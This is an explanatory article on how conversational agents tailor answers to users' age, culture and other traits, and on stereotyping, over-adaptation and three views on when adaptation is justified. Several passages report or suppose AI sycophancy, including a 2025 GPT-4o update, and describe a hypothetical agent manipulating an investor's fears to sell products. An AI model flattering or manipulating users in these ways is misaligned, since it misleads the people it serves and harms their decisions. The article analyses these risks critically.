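# Adapting conversational agents to users' age, culture and other characteristics, and the risks of over-adaptation

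## How conversational agents adapt to their users

A conversational agent is a program that people type or speak to in ordinary language. Most widely used agents, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Two people can ask the same agent the same question and get different answers because it has some information, right or wrong, about each of them. Adaptation is any change in an agent's content, tone or behaviour based on who the user is or seems to be.

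Personalisation adapts an agent to one person, using what that user has said, chosen or done. For example, a user who once mentioned a nut allergy gets recipes without nuts. Group-based adaptation uses a category the user belongs to, such as an age band, a gender or a nationality. Writers often use one word for both, as Sampson and Bogen (2025) do in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a guide to the technology from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. This hides a difference in evidence, since what is true of most people of a certain age may not be true of a particular user.

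If a 25-year-old man and a 72-year-old woman each ask a chatbot how to invest $20,000, a good answer depends heavily on when each will need the money, because shares can fall sharply and take years to recover. People of 72 are more likely than people of 25 to be living off their savings, so her age gives the chatbot a reason to ask when she will need it. But the chatbot cannot infer the answer from age alone, since she may be investing for a newborn grandchild and he may want a deposit on a flat in 18 months. Their ages also do not show whether either of them needs the word "bond" explained.

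### What can change

An agent can change its tone without changing the rest of the exchange. *Personalization in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2017) describes a bot for tasks such as booking a restaurant. Its designers wrote six versions of each of the bot's 15 stock sentences, one for each combination of two genders and three age bands. The wording was more formal and precise for older users.

Agents can go further and change the content of their answers. In *Towards a Unified User Modeling Language for Engineering Human Centered AI Systems*, Conrardy, Capozucca and Cabot (2025) asked an OpenAI model which exercises build muscle, giving it a different user profile each time. For a 30-year-old man with paraplegia, it suggested seated presses and rows. For an 80-year-old man, it suggested light exercises such as bodyweight squats and modified push-ups, and told him to consult a doctor or a fitness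 professional first. The researchers judged both answers better than the standard one, though they had not yet asked any users. The change for paraplegia is better justified than the change for age, because a man who cannot move his legs cannot squat, while a man of 80 may be frail or may have lifted weights for fifty years.

An agent's behaviour covers whether it answers a request, refuses it, asks something first or sends the user elsewhere. *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US think tank, gives examples for companion chatbots, including refusing sexual dialogue with a minor and giving a suicide hotline's number to a user whose messages suggest suicidal thoughts. An agent advising the two investors might ask about their time horizons before it recommends anything, or refer one of them to a licensed adviser.

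Whether an agent should ask or assume depends partly on the consequences of a wrong guess. In its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to weigh those consequences against the inconvenience of a question. A user who asks about colleges in Rochester should get an answer for Rochester, New York, with a note that the assistant has assumed this. A user who asks for the roster of "the Giants", a name that several teams share, should get a question back or an answer that covers all of them, unless the assistant remembers which team the user supports. By that test, an agent should ask about the time horizon, because the question takes one line and a wrong guess could cost an investor thousands of dollars. The 72-year-old's age makes the question more pressing, although a careful agent would ask both investors.

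An agent can judge how simple its words should be better from an investor's message than from their birth date. If one investor asks about expense ratios and another asks what a share is, the second needs simpler words.

### How information about the user reaches an answer

An agent can get information about a user from what the user states, what the agent infers, and what it has stored. A demographic cue is anything that signals a user's group, such as a stated age, a name, a dialect, or a voice. Memory is information about a user that the system stores across conversations and uses in later answers.

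Information about the user has to be stored outside the language model. IAPP's *A view from DC: we need to talk about chatbot privacy* explains that these models are "stateless", which means they keep nothing from one exchange to the next. When the 72-year-old sends her question, the surrounding software therefore adds it to a longer document, which usually begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every message. The document also includes any profile of her, any relevant memories and the conversation so far. The model processes all of this together to generate a reply. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, limits how much information about her the document can include.

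Conrardy and colleagues stored each user's profile as a structured file of facts such as age, nationality and disability, and put an instruction in front of it telling the model to "adapt your responses based on a given user profile". They also describe a two-step version, in which one model answers without any information about the user and another rewrites the answer to fit the profile. Many chatbots let users write part of this material themselves, as "custom instructions". Sampson and Bogen note that a date of birth from the user's account settings can go into the prompt, but can also control a filter that blocks certain answers whatever the model produces.

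An agent with memory has to store information about the user and retrieve it later. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gives a sample instruction for storing it, in which the model receives the old memory and the latest dialogue, picks out anything new about the user's personality, and returns one updated description of no more than 20 sentences. *MemLens* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for retrieval. The system prompt contains a general profile, and when a question comes in, the system searches a database for stored notes close to it in meaning, ranks them by relevance and past usefulness, and adds the best ones to the prompt. With a note that the 72-year-old is saving for her granddaughter's university fees, the agent would not have to ask about her time horizon.

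Companies differ in what they store and when. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved notes only during a conversation. It could save details that users asked it to remember, as well as others that seemed useful for later chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that since 2025 a background process has also reviewed past chats and compiled a summary of the user, and that in June 2026 the company rebuilt the whole system around this process. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the agent may also draw on files and connected email, and looks for stored context only when it is likely to improve the reply. Google's Gemini can connect to a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, according to ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026). Anthropic's Claude saves topics as the user chats, in short files that the user can edit. By default it leaves out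 a list of subjects that includes health, race, religion and politics but not age, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. They identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few, though hardly enough to change the finding. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. Only two of the 80 users were 65 or older, so the sample shows little about what ChatGPT stores on older people.

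Unlike these methods, training changes the model itself and so affects everyone who uses it. Users and paid raters mark which answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so this training can encourage sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic. According to *SpecEval* (2025), the company explained that it had weighted the feedback signals badly. Developers can also train a model further on examples chosen for a particular group or profession, but Sampson and Bogen point out that they seldom do this for a single person.

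### What a model infers

Implicit personalisation is adaptation to traits that the agent infers rather than ones the user states. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested how little information can trigger it. They generated 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. Some users stated their age, gender, race or social class. Others did not, but mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup or trips to the mall. The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the user's group from the numbers inside the model. With Google's Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of conversations without them.

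Even when users stated their gender, the probe still read the wrong one from Meta's Llama 3.1 in up to 38.6% of cases where the topics clashed with it. Users would have had trouble discovering such inferences by asking. When users who had stated nothing asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of conversations.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on an older Llama model and could identify a user's age band with 98% accuracy. They took this as evidence that the model holds a "user model", an internal picture of the person it is talking to. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier that used only the wording of the conversations, without a language model, also reached 98% on age. The probes' accuracy therefore cannot show that a user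 model exists, although the model may still have one. This objection applies less to Neplenbroek and colleagues, who trained their probes on the users' introductions alone. A probe trained only on statements such as "I am Asian" cannot have learned from them to associate miso soup with Asian users, so that link has to come from the language model.

Experiments that alter the internal signal and observe the output give firmer evidence. When Chen and colleagues asked their model about travel to Hawaii, it offered direct and connecting flights. When they pushed its internal state towards "low socioeconomic status", it replied that there were no direct flights. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, instead removed the signal that a cue had produced. In five models, this could suppress the cue's effect on recommendations, often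 better than an instruction to ignore demographics. So at least part of what the probes detect shapes answers. The Hawaii reply also shows a failure of first-person fairness, which means fairness to the chatbot's user rather than to people it helps make decisions about, such as job applicants.

Agents can respond differently to the same trait depending on how it is conveyed. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) signalled users' ages through direct statements, names and earlier chats. On a set of moral dilemmas from Reddit, the small gap between answers for users aged 35 to 54 and those for users over 55 reversed when age was conveyed through human-written chat history instead of stated directly. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), no speech model adapted correctly to both children and adults when the voice was the only clue to age, and spoken input shifted answers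 towards those meant for a child. A 72-year-old might therefore get different advice depending on whether she typed her age, spoke her question or had mentioned her pension the week before.

### How people adjust to their listeners

Long before chatbots existed, linguists were studying how people adapt to one another. In the 1960s the sociologist Harvey Sacks lectured on "recipient design", the idea that speakers judge what a listener is likely to understand, choose their words to match, and use the listener's reaction to decide whether to clarify. Allan Bell developed a related idea, audience design, which holds that people shift their style mainly in response to their audience. Bell had studied newsreaders in New Zealand who worked for two radio stations from the same studio. They read the same news in a different accent for each station, including how they pronounced a "t", and each accent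 resembled the speech of that station's listeners.

Howard Giles and other social psychologists studied why speakers adjust their speech to the person they are talking to, and how listeners react. Their work from the 1970s grew into communication accommodation theory. Its central term is convergence, a shift towards the other person's way of speaking; its opposite is divergence. Listeners mostly like convergence, but their opinion depends on the motive they see in it. French Canadian listeners responded more warmly to an English Canadian who switched to French if they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers than if they thought the situation had forced the switch.

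Speakers can also over-accommodate, adjusting more than the listener needs, as when someone shouts at a blind person. The best-studied case is elderspeak, the simplified, slow or overfamiliar speech that some people use with older adults. It includes short sentences, repetition, endearments such as "sweetie", and "we" in place of "you" ("Are we ready for our lunch?"). Many older adults find it patronising. The psychologist Susan Kemper found that caregivers and volunteers spoke this way to healthy, active older people as well as to people with dementia, so they were responding to age more than to any difficulty in understanding.

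Speakers who converge adjust to how the other person talks, whereas those who use elderspeak adjust to a belief about what people of that age can follow. An agent that converges with the 72-year-old will discuss expense ratios once she has brought them up, while one that over-accommodates will compare her savings to a piggy bank. The 2017 restaurant bot also adapted to age, but its designers made the opposite guess about older people and gave them the most formal and precise wording.

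### Over-adaptation and manipulation

Over-adaptation means adjusting more than the user's needs, wishes or situation warrant. It has several forms, which can occur together. Elderspeak, for instance, is usually over-accommodation based on a stereotype.

| Form | What goes wrong | With the 72-year-old investor |
|---|---|---|
| Over-accommodation | The agent adjusts its manner of speech for a need the user does not have | It explains what interest is to a retired accountant |
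| Over-personalisation | The agent uses stored facts where they are irrelevant, repetitive or distort the answer | It remembers that she gardens, and steers her towards shares in garden centres |
| Stereotyping | The agent draws conclusions about her from beliefs about her group, without enough evidence about her | It assumes that she dislikes risk and never mentions shares |
| Sycophancy | The agent puts her approval ahead of accuracy or good advice | It praises her plan to put the whole sum into one company |

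Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, usually without their noticing. Whether an agent is manipulative depends on how it influences someone, not on how closely it tailors its replies. The piggy-bank answer is condescending, but the 72-year-old can see that and ignore it. The agent would be manipulating her if it stored a note that she is afraid of outliving her savings, then brought up that fear whenever she hesitated over a product the agent's owner wanted to sell. This would be true even if every fact in its replies were correct and the tone suited her perfectly. If the agent used the same note to show her how long $20,000 would last at different rates of spending, it would be tailoring its answer just as closely, but she could check the figures and make up her own mind.

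## Three views on whether an agent should adapt to who the user is

People who build and study conversational agents disagree about how an agent should use information about a user's identity. Some want it to adapt to the user's group, because an answer written for nobody in particular tends to suit some groups better than others. Some want it to give everyone the same answer unless a user asks for something different. Others want it to adapt to what each person says and does, within legal and company limits.

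Suppose the 72-year-old investor mentions her age while asking what to do with her $20,000. An agent that adapts to her group would start by assuming what is typical at 72, perhaps that she will need the money soon, and would change its advice if she corrected it. An agent that adapts only on request would give her the same answer it gives the 25-year-old, and might ask both when they need the money. An agent that adapts to her as an individual would use her remark last month that she is saving for her granddaughter. Most writers who hold one of these positions also borrow from the others.

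### Adapting to the group

The case for group-based adaptation begins with the claim that no answer is neutral. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, give the example of WebGPT, an early question-answering system from OpenAI, which described mainly Western and American customs when someone asked it what a wedding looks like. A couple in Ohio could use that answer as it stood, while a couple in Jaipur would have to explain what they wanted instead. To serve both equally well, the system has to give them different answers, and their background is a clue to which answer each couple needs. The system can use that clue before either couple has said much about their own taste.

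Computer scientists have used groups to make quick first guesses about users since the 1970s. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described how a good librarian helps a stranger who asks for books about China. The librarian can see roughly how old the person is, assumes that they do not read Chinese until something suggests otherwise, and asks a few questions to find out whether they are a tourist, a student or a scholar. Rich wanted computers to do the same. Long questionnaires would annoy people, and psychologists had shown that people describe themselves unreliably. Learning from people's behaviour might take many sessions. Rich therefore proposed giving the program "stereotypes", clusters of traits that tend to occur together, so that one or two facts about a person would produce a set of guesses. Rich used the word for any such cluster, from "feminist" to "scientist", whether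 the evidence for it was good or bad.

The program Grundy used stereotypes of readers to recommend novels. Each stereotype listed traits with a value, usually between −5 and 5, and a confidence rating between 0 and 1,000. For a "sports person", liking for thrills was 5 with a confidence of 700, and liking for romance was −5 with a confidence of 500. When two stereotypes disagreed about a trait on this kind of scale, Grundy averaged the values, weighted by confidence, so a value of 4 with a confidence of 600 and a value of −2 with a confidence of 300 would give 2. Grundy also applied an "any person" stereotype to everyone, with middling values and very low confidence, so almost anything it learned about someone would outweigh it.

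Rich reproduces a session with a user called John Greene. Grundy inferred from his first name that he was a man, and therefore that he could tolerate violence in a story and had little interest in romance. He included "Jewish" in a list of words describing himself, and Grundy inferred from this that he was politically liberal and interested in religious questions. It then suggested *Earth Angels*, a book about a Catholic schoolgirl who nearly becomes a nun. When he turned it down, Grundy went through its reasons for the suggestion one at a time, found that he did not care about man's relationship to God, and replaced its guess with that fact. It later suggested Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49*, which appealed to him.

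Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. When it used its picture of the user to choose books, they said they might like 102 of its suggestions and would not like 39, a success rate of 72%. When it chose books at random, the figures were 54 and 60, or 47%. Part of this gain may come from how Grundy presented the books, because it described its chosen books by the features it expected the user to enjoy and the random ones by features picked at random. The users had also described themselves in their own words, so the test does not isolate what Grundy gained from gender or religion. Its initial guess about men was partly wrong for this group. It expected them to want fast, suspenseful books, but the men who used it were mostly intellectuals who also liked philosophical novels and classics, and Grundy lowered its values for speed and suspense as it went along. By contrast, the stereotypes that predicted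 an interest in the conflict between art and science, such as "intellectual" and "scientist", were right for nine users out of ten.

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* inspired several later systems, according to *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024), a survey of the field. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) describes an experiment that used a cruder grouping, by gender. Weber and Castillo changed a search engine's response to "Wagner" so that women got the Wikipedia page on the composer and men got the website of a company that makes paint sprayers, and user satisfaction rose.

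Supporters of culturally competent agents make a similar argument about customs and beliefs. In medicine and social work, cultural competence means being able to serve people whose way of life differs from the professional's own. A woman with diabetes might mention that she is Muslim and ask an agent to plan her meals for a month that includes Ramadan. An agent that ignores her religion will plan lunches for days when she may be fasting, whereas a competent one will ask whether she intends to fast and, if she does, tell her to talk to her doctor about her medication first. Many Muslims with diabetes do not fast, so the agent should not assume that she will, but her religion gives it a reason to ask. Starting from a person's culture also doesn't have to narrow the answer. Kirk and colleagues point out that a person planning a wedding may want an agent to begin from their own customs and still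 describe other ways of doing things.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. They object to AI researchers' habit of counting any difference between groups as bias. As examples of the results, they cite Google's Gemini producing pictures of racially diverse Nazis and recommending Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China, and Claude stating that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They found that 32 of the 37 fairness tests they reviewed for language models were based on the assumption that a fair model ignores group differences.

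They call the missing ability difference awareness, and built eight sets of questions, 16,000 in all, to measure it. The right answer distinguishes between groups in only half of them. Some of the questions have factual answers. For instance, a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. Others, such as whether a Lakota or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, depend on values, which the researchers state openly.

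A model gets two scores on each set. In a set with 1,000 questions of each kind, let A be the number of times the model correctly picks out a group, and F the number of times it picks out a group when it should have treated both alike. Then:

DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + F)

DiffAware measures whether the model identifies differences between groups when they matter, and CtxtAware measures whether it differentiates only when they matter. A model that always reported a difference, and chose the right group whenever there was one, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

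The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored 0.95 or more on two popular fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its DiffAware score, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the model to notice differences raised DiffAware and lowered CtxtAware, so the researchers doubted that any single instruction could teach a model when a difference is relevant. Newer models have since replaced all ten and may score quite differently.

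This work gives only partial support to group-based adaptation. Nearly all the questions are about groups the user asks about, rather than groups the user belongs to. Even if a model correctly states that the law protects wearing a hijab, that doesn't establish how it should change its answers for a Muslim user. Wang and colleagues also warn that in the wrong setting, treating groups differently is unfair discrimination and makes group differences look fixed and legitimate. As a rough guide to when different treatment is appropriate, they suggest the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities that most benefit the worst off.

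The most serious problem with group-based adaptation is that a guess that is right for most of a group will be wrong for some members, often the same ones each time. In the Wagner experiment, a woman who wants to paint her fence gets results about the composer, and average user satisfaction could rise even if the results became worse for her. The company running the system also chooses the groups, and its choice may suit the company better than the user. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* also mentions the travel site Orbitz, which divided its visitors into Mac and PC users and recommended pricier hotels to the Mac users.

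Rich's answer to the problem of the untypical member was that a stereotype is "an expression of a tendency and not an absolute truth", and that what the program learns about the individual should override it. For this to work, someone has to notice when the stereotype is wrong. Rich saw that early guesses affect which questions the program asks later, and so influence its final picture of the user more than later evidence does. John Greene could correct Grundy because it suggested a book and then asked him what was wrong with it. If a chatbot leaves shares out of its advice to a 72-year-old without telling her, she has no visible guess to correct. Asking may not help her, since the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested hardly ever named the group they had inferred. Rich's answer is therefore much stronger for agents that make their guesses visible.

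### Adapting only on request

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that an agent should use a person's identity only when that person wants it to. They describe a high-school student who asks a chatbot which universities to consider. The student gives no hint of race in one version, says they are Black in a second, and mentions volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities in a third. In the second case, a chatbot might reasonably add historically Black colleges to its list, because there is little reason to mention race in such a request except to have it taken into account. In the third, the student is describing their experience and has not asked the chatbot to consider race.

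The argument distinguishes what a message reveals about someone from what that person wants done with it. People constantly reveal their identity, mostly by accident, through the food they mention, the sports they play and how they build sentences. These cues are unreliable, since anyone can enjoy Japanese films or play basketball. Even when an agent guesses correctly, the person may not want the guess to affect the answer. Kantharuban and colleagues see a parallel with discrimination when people get different answers to the same request because of their race. They recall redlining, the practice of denying housing and services to Black people and other minorities outside certain areas of US cities. An agent that guesses a user's race and recommends a neighbourhood to match could help keep such divisions in place, even if the recommendation is meant to be useful. The user would probably not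 notice, because each person sees only their own answer.

Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that when the user has not asked for personalisation, the agent should use assumptions that do not depend on demographic groups. It should tell users when it uses their identity and let them control how and when it does so. The researchers do not think that all bias towards a user's identity is bad, and they accept that ignoring identity can deny some people a service that others get by default.

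*Stereotype or Personalization?* leaves it somewhat unclear what counts as wanting personalisation. A 72-year-old who writes "I'm 72, how should I invest $20,000?" has probably mentioned her age because she thinks it affects the answer, but she has not asked for simpler words. A sensible version of the rule would let her age affect the advice but not the wording, though the agent would still have to infer how she meant each fact to be used.

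*Personalization Without Stereotyping*, the study of speech models, avoids this difficulty by counting demographic tailoring as good only when the user explicitly requests it. The researchers note that one other test rewards a model for adjusting its reply to a speaker's gender without a request, and another rewards it for copying the speaker's accent, so the same behaviour can be rewarded in one test and count as stereotyping in another. The researchers also refused to define good adaptation for elderly speakers, because they would have had to assume something about older people's needs or mental abilities, which might itself be a stereotype. They put adults of all ages into one category. Each model received a spoken question with descriptions of a child and an adult, and had to answer in the style that suited the speaker. Another language model then judged whether the answer was aimed at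 a child or an adult.

Testing for first-person fairness, or fairness to the person using the chatbot, is one way to check whether an agent keeps to the rule. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed the first message of real conversations with a different user name attached. If only the name changes, any consistent difference in the answers must come from it. The researchers compared many answers to each message because a chatbot can answer the same question differently even for the same person. In one example, the user asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot suggests education projects to women and engineering projects to men more often than chance would produce, the name has affected how it interprets the request.

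The example is hard for both sides. More women than men work in early childhood education, so a guess based on the name might be right more often than chance. But a female engineer who received that guess would see, again, that people do not expect her to be one. The obvious solution, which requires no guess about gender, is to cover both meanings or ask which one the user intended.

Eloundou and colleagues briefly argue both sides of whether an agent should ever adapt to a user's group, but do not settle the question. An agent cannot reliably tell someone's gender or race from a name, which is a reason to ignore what a name suggests. But an agent that tries to be as useful as possible on average may do better by taking it into account in certain contexts. Their definition of first-person fairness requires high-quality answers for everyone and no harmful stereotypes, but it does not require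 identical answers. OpenAI also stated in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) that it wants ChatGPT to tailor its responses to what users prefer. First-person fairness therefore supports the rule against unrequested changes that harm a user, but leaves open whether an agent should make harmless ones, such as choosing a female main character in a story for a user with a female name.

Critics of adaptation on request can argue from its supporters' own findings that giving everyone the standard answer may not serve everyone equally. Kantharuban and colleagues found that people who don't mention their race already get answers close to those that white users get, so the standard answer may fit white users better than others.

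Philosophers and lawyers distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone unequally because of the group they belong to. Indirect discrimination means treating everyone alike in a way that leaves one group worse off. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, applies the distinction to chatbots. A chatbot that recommends different jobs to a user because she is a woman discriminates against her directly. One that suggests Italian food to nearly everyone and Ethiopian food to almost nobody may discriminate indirectly, because its answers satisfy some users' preferences less well than others'. Adapting only on request reduces the risk of direct discrimination but not of indirect discrimination, while adapting to users' groups has the reverse effect. The same people are often exposed to both risks, so the researchers describe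 them as being in a double bind.

Some philosophers would reserve the word "discrimination" for direct discrimination. On their view, a chatbot that never suggests Ethiopian food gives poor service but does not wrong anyone in the way that stereotyping does. This view makes it easier to defend giving every user the same answer, although the distinction may not reassure a person who keeps getting poor service on questions about health or education.

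In some fields, US law gives companies another reason to be careful about unrequested tailoring. The Fair Housing Act prohibits housing advertisements that target people by race or gender, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discriminatory advertising of financial services. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues think it is unclear how these laws apply to a chatbot's recommendations, particularly when nobody has paid for them. The question will become more urgent if companies connect chatbots to their advertising systems.

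People who favour adaptation on request can reply that the agent should fix a narrow answer by widening it for everyone. It can include a historically Black college in the list it gives every student, or ask every couple what sort of wedding they have in mind. The agent then profiles nobody, and the student in Ohio learns about colleges that might not otherwise have come up. This seems right where an answer has room for more options, but a person who asks what to cook tonight wants a handful of ideas, and five dishes cannot represent every cuisine. Supporters of this view can add that anyone who wants a tailored answer can ask for one in a few words. Asking takes little effort each time, but that effort falls on the people whom the standard answer does not fit, as Kantharuban and colleagues acknowledge. Some of them will also not know to ask. A student who has never heard of historically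 Black colleges may not realise that mentioning race would change the list.

### Adapting to the individual

If neither the average member of a group nor the average user resembles the person asking, an agent could try to learn about that person instead, as Rich came to emphasise. *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) criticised designing a system around one "canonical" or typical user. One study of text editors suggested that experts need commands with as few keystrokes as possible, while another suggested that beginners do better with full English words, so an editor built for the average of the two would not suit either very well. Rich still wanted the system to start with guesses based on its usual users and on facts such as the person's job title. Each session would then replace some of these guesses with evidence, until the system's model of the user described that one person. In this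 design, group knowledge is useful mainly at the beginning, so it matters more for people who use the system only a few times.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, make the modern case for adapting language models to their users. "Alignment" means training a model to behave as people want. Hundreds of millions of people use these models and want different, often incompatible things, so no single way of behaving will satisfy them all. Developers pay a few people to rate answers, and those people set the seemingly neutral standard. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". According to their 2023 paper, five contractors supplied half of the ratings data for WebGPT, the system in the American weddings example, and about 20 workers supplied 80% in a project at Anthropic. On this argument, a model that treats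 all users alike has already adapted to its raters, and the remaining choice is whether to give users a say.

They describe personalised alignment with a small change to the formula for a language model. A model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It assigns each possible next word a probability that depends on the words so far, written p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎), where wₜ is the next word and w₍<ₜ₎ is the words before it. In a personalised model, the probability also depends on the user, written p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ is whatever information the system has about user i. They compare the result to a bespoke suit, since a suit off the rack fits people of average build quite well but a tailor can fit anyone.

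The formula does not restrict what Uᵢ contains, so a system could fill it with a group label as easily as with a person's own requests. Kirk and colleagues (2023) distinguish three things a model might adapt to: the user's communication preferences, such as length and formality; knowledge about the user, such as an investor's risk tolerance or a patient's medical history; and the user's values, including religious and political ones. They warn that a system with little data on someone may fill the gaps with information from similar users or with assumptions about their age or country. They regard this as profiling, because it puts people into categories without their consent. As a possible safeguard, they mention DeepMind's rule for its chatbot Sparrow: "do not make assumptions about the user".

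A user may reasonably want a rude or sarcastic agent, but a racist one could harm other people. To set how far users may shape an agent, Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control, where a choice at a lower level cannot override a restriction at a higher one.

| Level | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed restrictions | Lawmakers decide, and the company that provides the model must enforce the limits | No terrorist content, no child abuse material, no threats of violence |
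| Optional restrictions and requirements | The company that provides the model, or one that builds an application with it | Whether to allow jokes from a political extreme; whether to give several viewpoints on legalising cannabis |
| Personal choices | The user | Tone, length, reading level, what the agent remembers |

Kirk and colleagues connect these limits to older arguments about freedom. John Stuart Mill held that society may interfere with a person's choices only to prevent harm to others, which would allow a great deal of personalisation. Rawls might defend a user's right to an agent that represents their politics, as long as this did not threaten the stability of society. Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas put more weight on the community, and might ask whether personalised agents serve the common good. The proposal mostly settles who sets the limits, leaving lawmakers and companies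 to decide what they should be, and does not choose between these philosophers. Some limits will still depend on a user's group, such as protective rules for minors.

An agent that adapts closely to one person may tell that person what they want to hear. A 25-year-old who responds warmly when an agent is optimistic about shares, and breaks off the conversation when it mentions losses, is training it to leave the losses out. Kirk and colleagues list this kind of bias reinforcement among the main risks, and worry that it could divide a society if millions of people each get their own opinions back. Bertie Vidgen, one of the co-authors, said when the Oxford Internet Institute announced the paper that personalised models seem an obvious win, but "only up to a point". The paper does not claim that personalisation leads to results that users would endorse on reflection.

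The levels of control offer an answer to this objection, since a company can require its agent to present several views on a disputed question, or let users choose the tone of an answer but not its facts. However, the proposal does more to protect other people from a personalised agent than to protect its user. The fixed restrictions deal mainly with content that is illegal or severely harmful, and flattering investment advice will often be neither. Everything else depends on what the company chooses to require, and Kirk and colleagues list profit among the motives for that choice. Mill's principle also gives the 25-year-old little protection, because he is harming himself.

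Individual adaptation also has a practical weakness because the agent knows nothing about a new user. It can give a standard answer, ask questions, or guess from the user's group, so the disagreement between the other two positions comes up again with every new user. People who use an agent only once or twice never get past this stage. Those who need the most adaptation also have to give the most feedback, and Kirk and colleagues point out that this burden could fall mainly on minorities. The more an agent learns about users to avoid guessing, the more private information it has to hold.

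### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that researchers can measure, and some depends on values. Evidence can also inform the questions of value by showing who would be worse off under each choice, and how.

1. How much does a person's group improve a guess about what they need, once the agent has read their message? If age or nationality adds a lot, group-based adaptation has a real advantage. If the message already contains most of the useful information, it has very little. The answer probably varies by subject.

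2. How much worse does a standard answer serve people who are unlike the user it happens to fit, and can a broader answer close the gap? Researchers could ask people from several groups to rate a standard answer, a broader one and an adapted one without knowing which is which. If the broader answer did as well as the adapted one, there would be little reason to guess anyone's group.

3. Who bears the cost of wrong guesses? Average satisfaction cannot show this. It would take separate results for people who are untypical of their group, such as older investors with long time horizons, and some measure of how serious each mistake was.

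4. Do the people who would gain from adaptation ask for it? If most of them do, or would after a short prompt, then waiting for a request costs little. If many do not know that they can ask, or do not know what to ask for, the rule will leave them with worse answers.

5. Does an agent that follows a person's preferences leave them better off, or only better pleased? Individual adaptation looks much stronger if people who have used such an agent for months make sounder decisions than people who used a standard one. Higher ratings alone would not show this, because people also give high ratings to flattery.

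6. Can an agent reliably tell when a difference between people is relevant? Tests like those of Wang and colleagues could show this if researchers extended them to the user's own group. If agents are poor at it, a simple rule such as waiting for a request may do less harm than a better principle that they apply badly.

7. Is it worse to give someone a stereotyped answer or one that was written with other people in mind? This is a question of value, and people who agree on all the facts may still answer it differently. Surveys and experiments can show how much each kind of answer harms people in a given setting, and which risk the people exposed to both would rather take.

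8. Who should set the limits on what users may choose? Kirk and colleagues leave a large area to companies. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how closely the limits that companies set match those that users and the wider public would choose after seeing the consequences, and researchers could compare the two.

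## Different behaviour for children and teenagers

Someone can believe that adults should decide how an agent adapts to them and still want it to treat a 14-year-old differently, whether or not the 14-year-old asks. This is group-based adaptation, because the agent acts on the user's age band before it knows much about the user. Supporters of adapting to age in this way give reasons that do not apply to gender, race or nationality.

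### Why age might be a special case

Waiting for a request makes sense if people are good judges of their own interests and are entitled to take risks with their own lives. Societies assume this of adults but not of children. Mill excluded children from his harm principle, and most countries set minimum ages for buying alcohol and signing contracts. Age limits are also fairer than rules based on race, because every adult was once subject to them and children outgrow them, whereas a rule based on race would apply to the same people all their lives. The argument for treating children differently does not extend to a 72-year-old, because the law presumes that adults of any age can decide for themselves.

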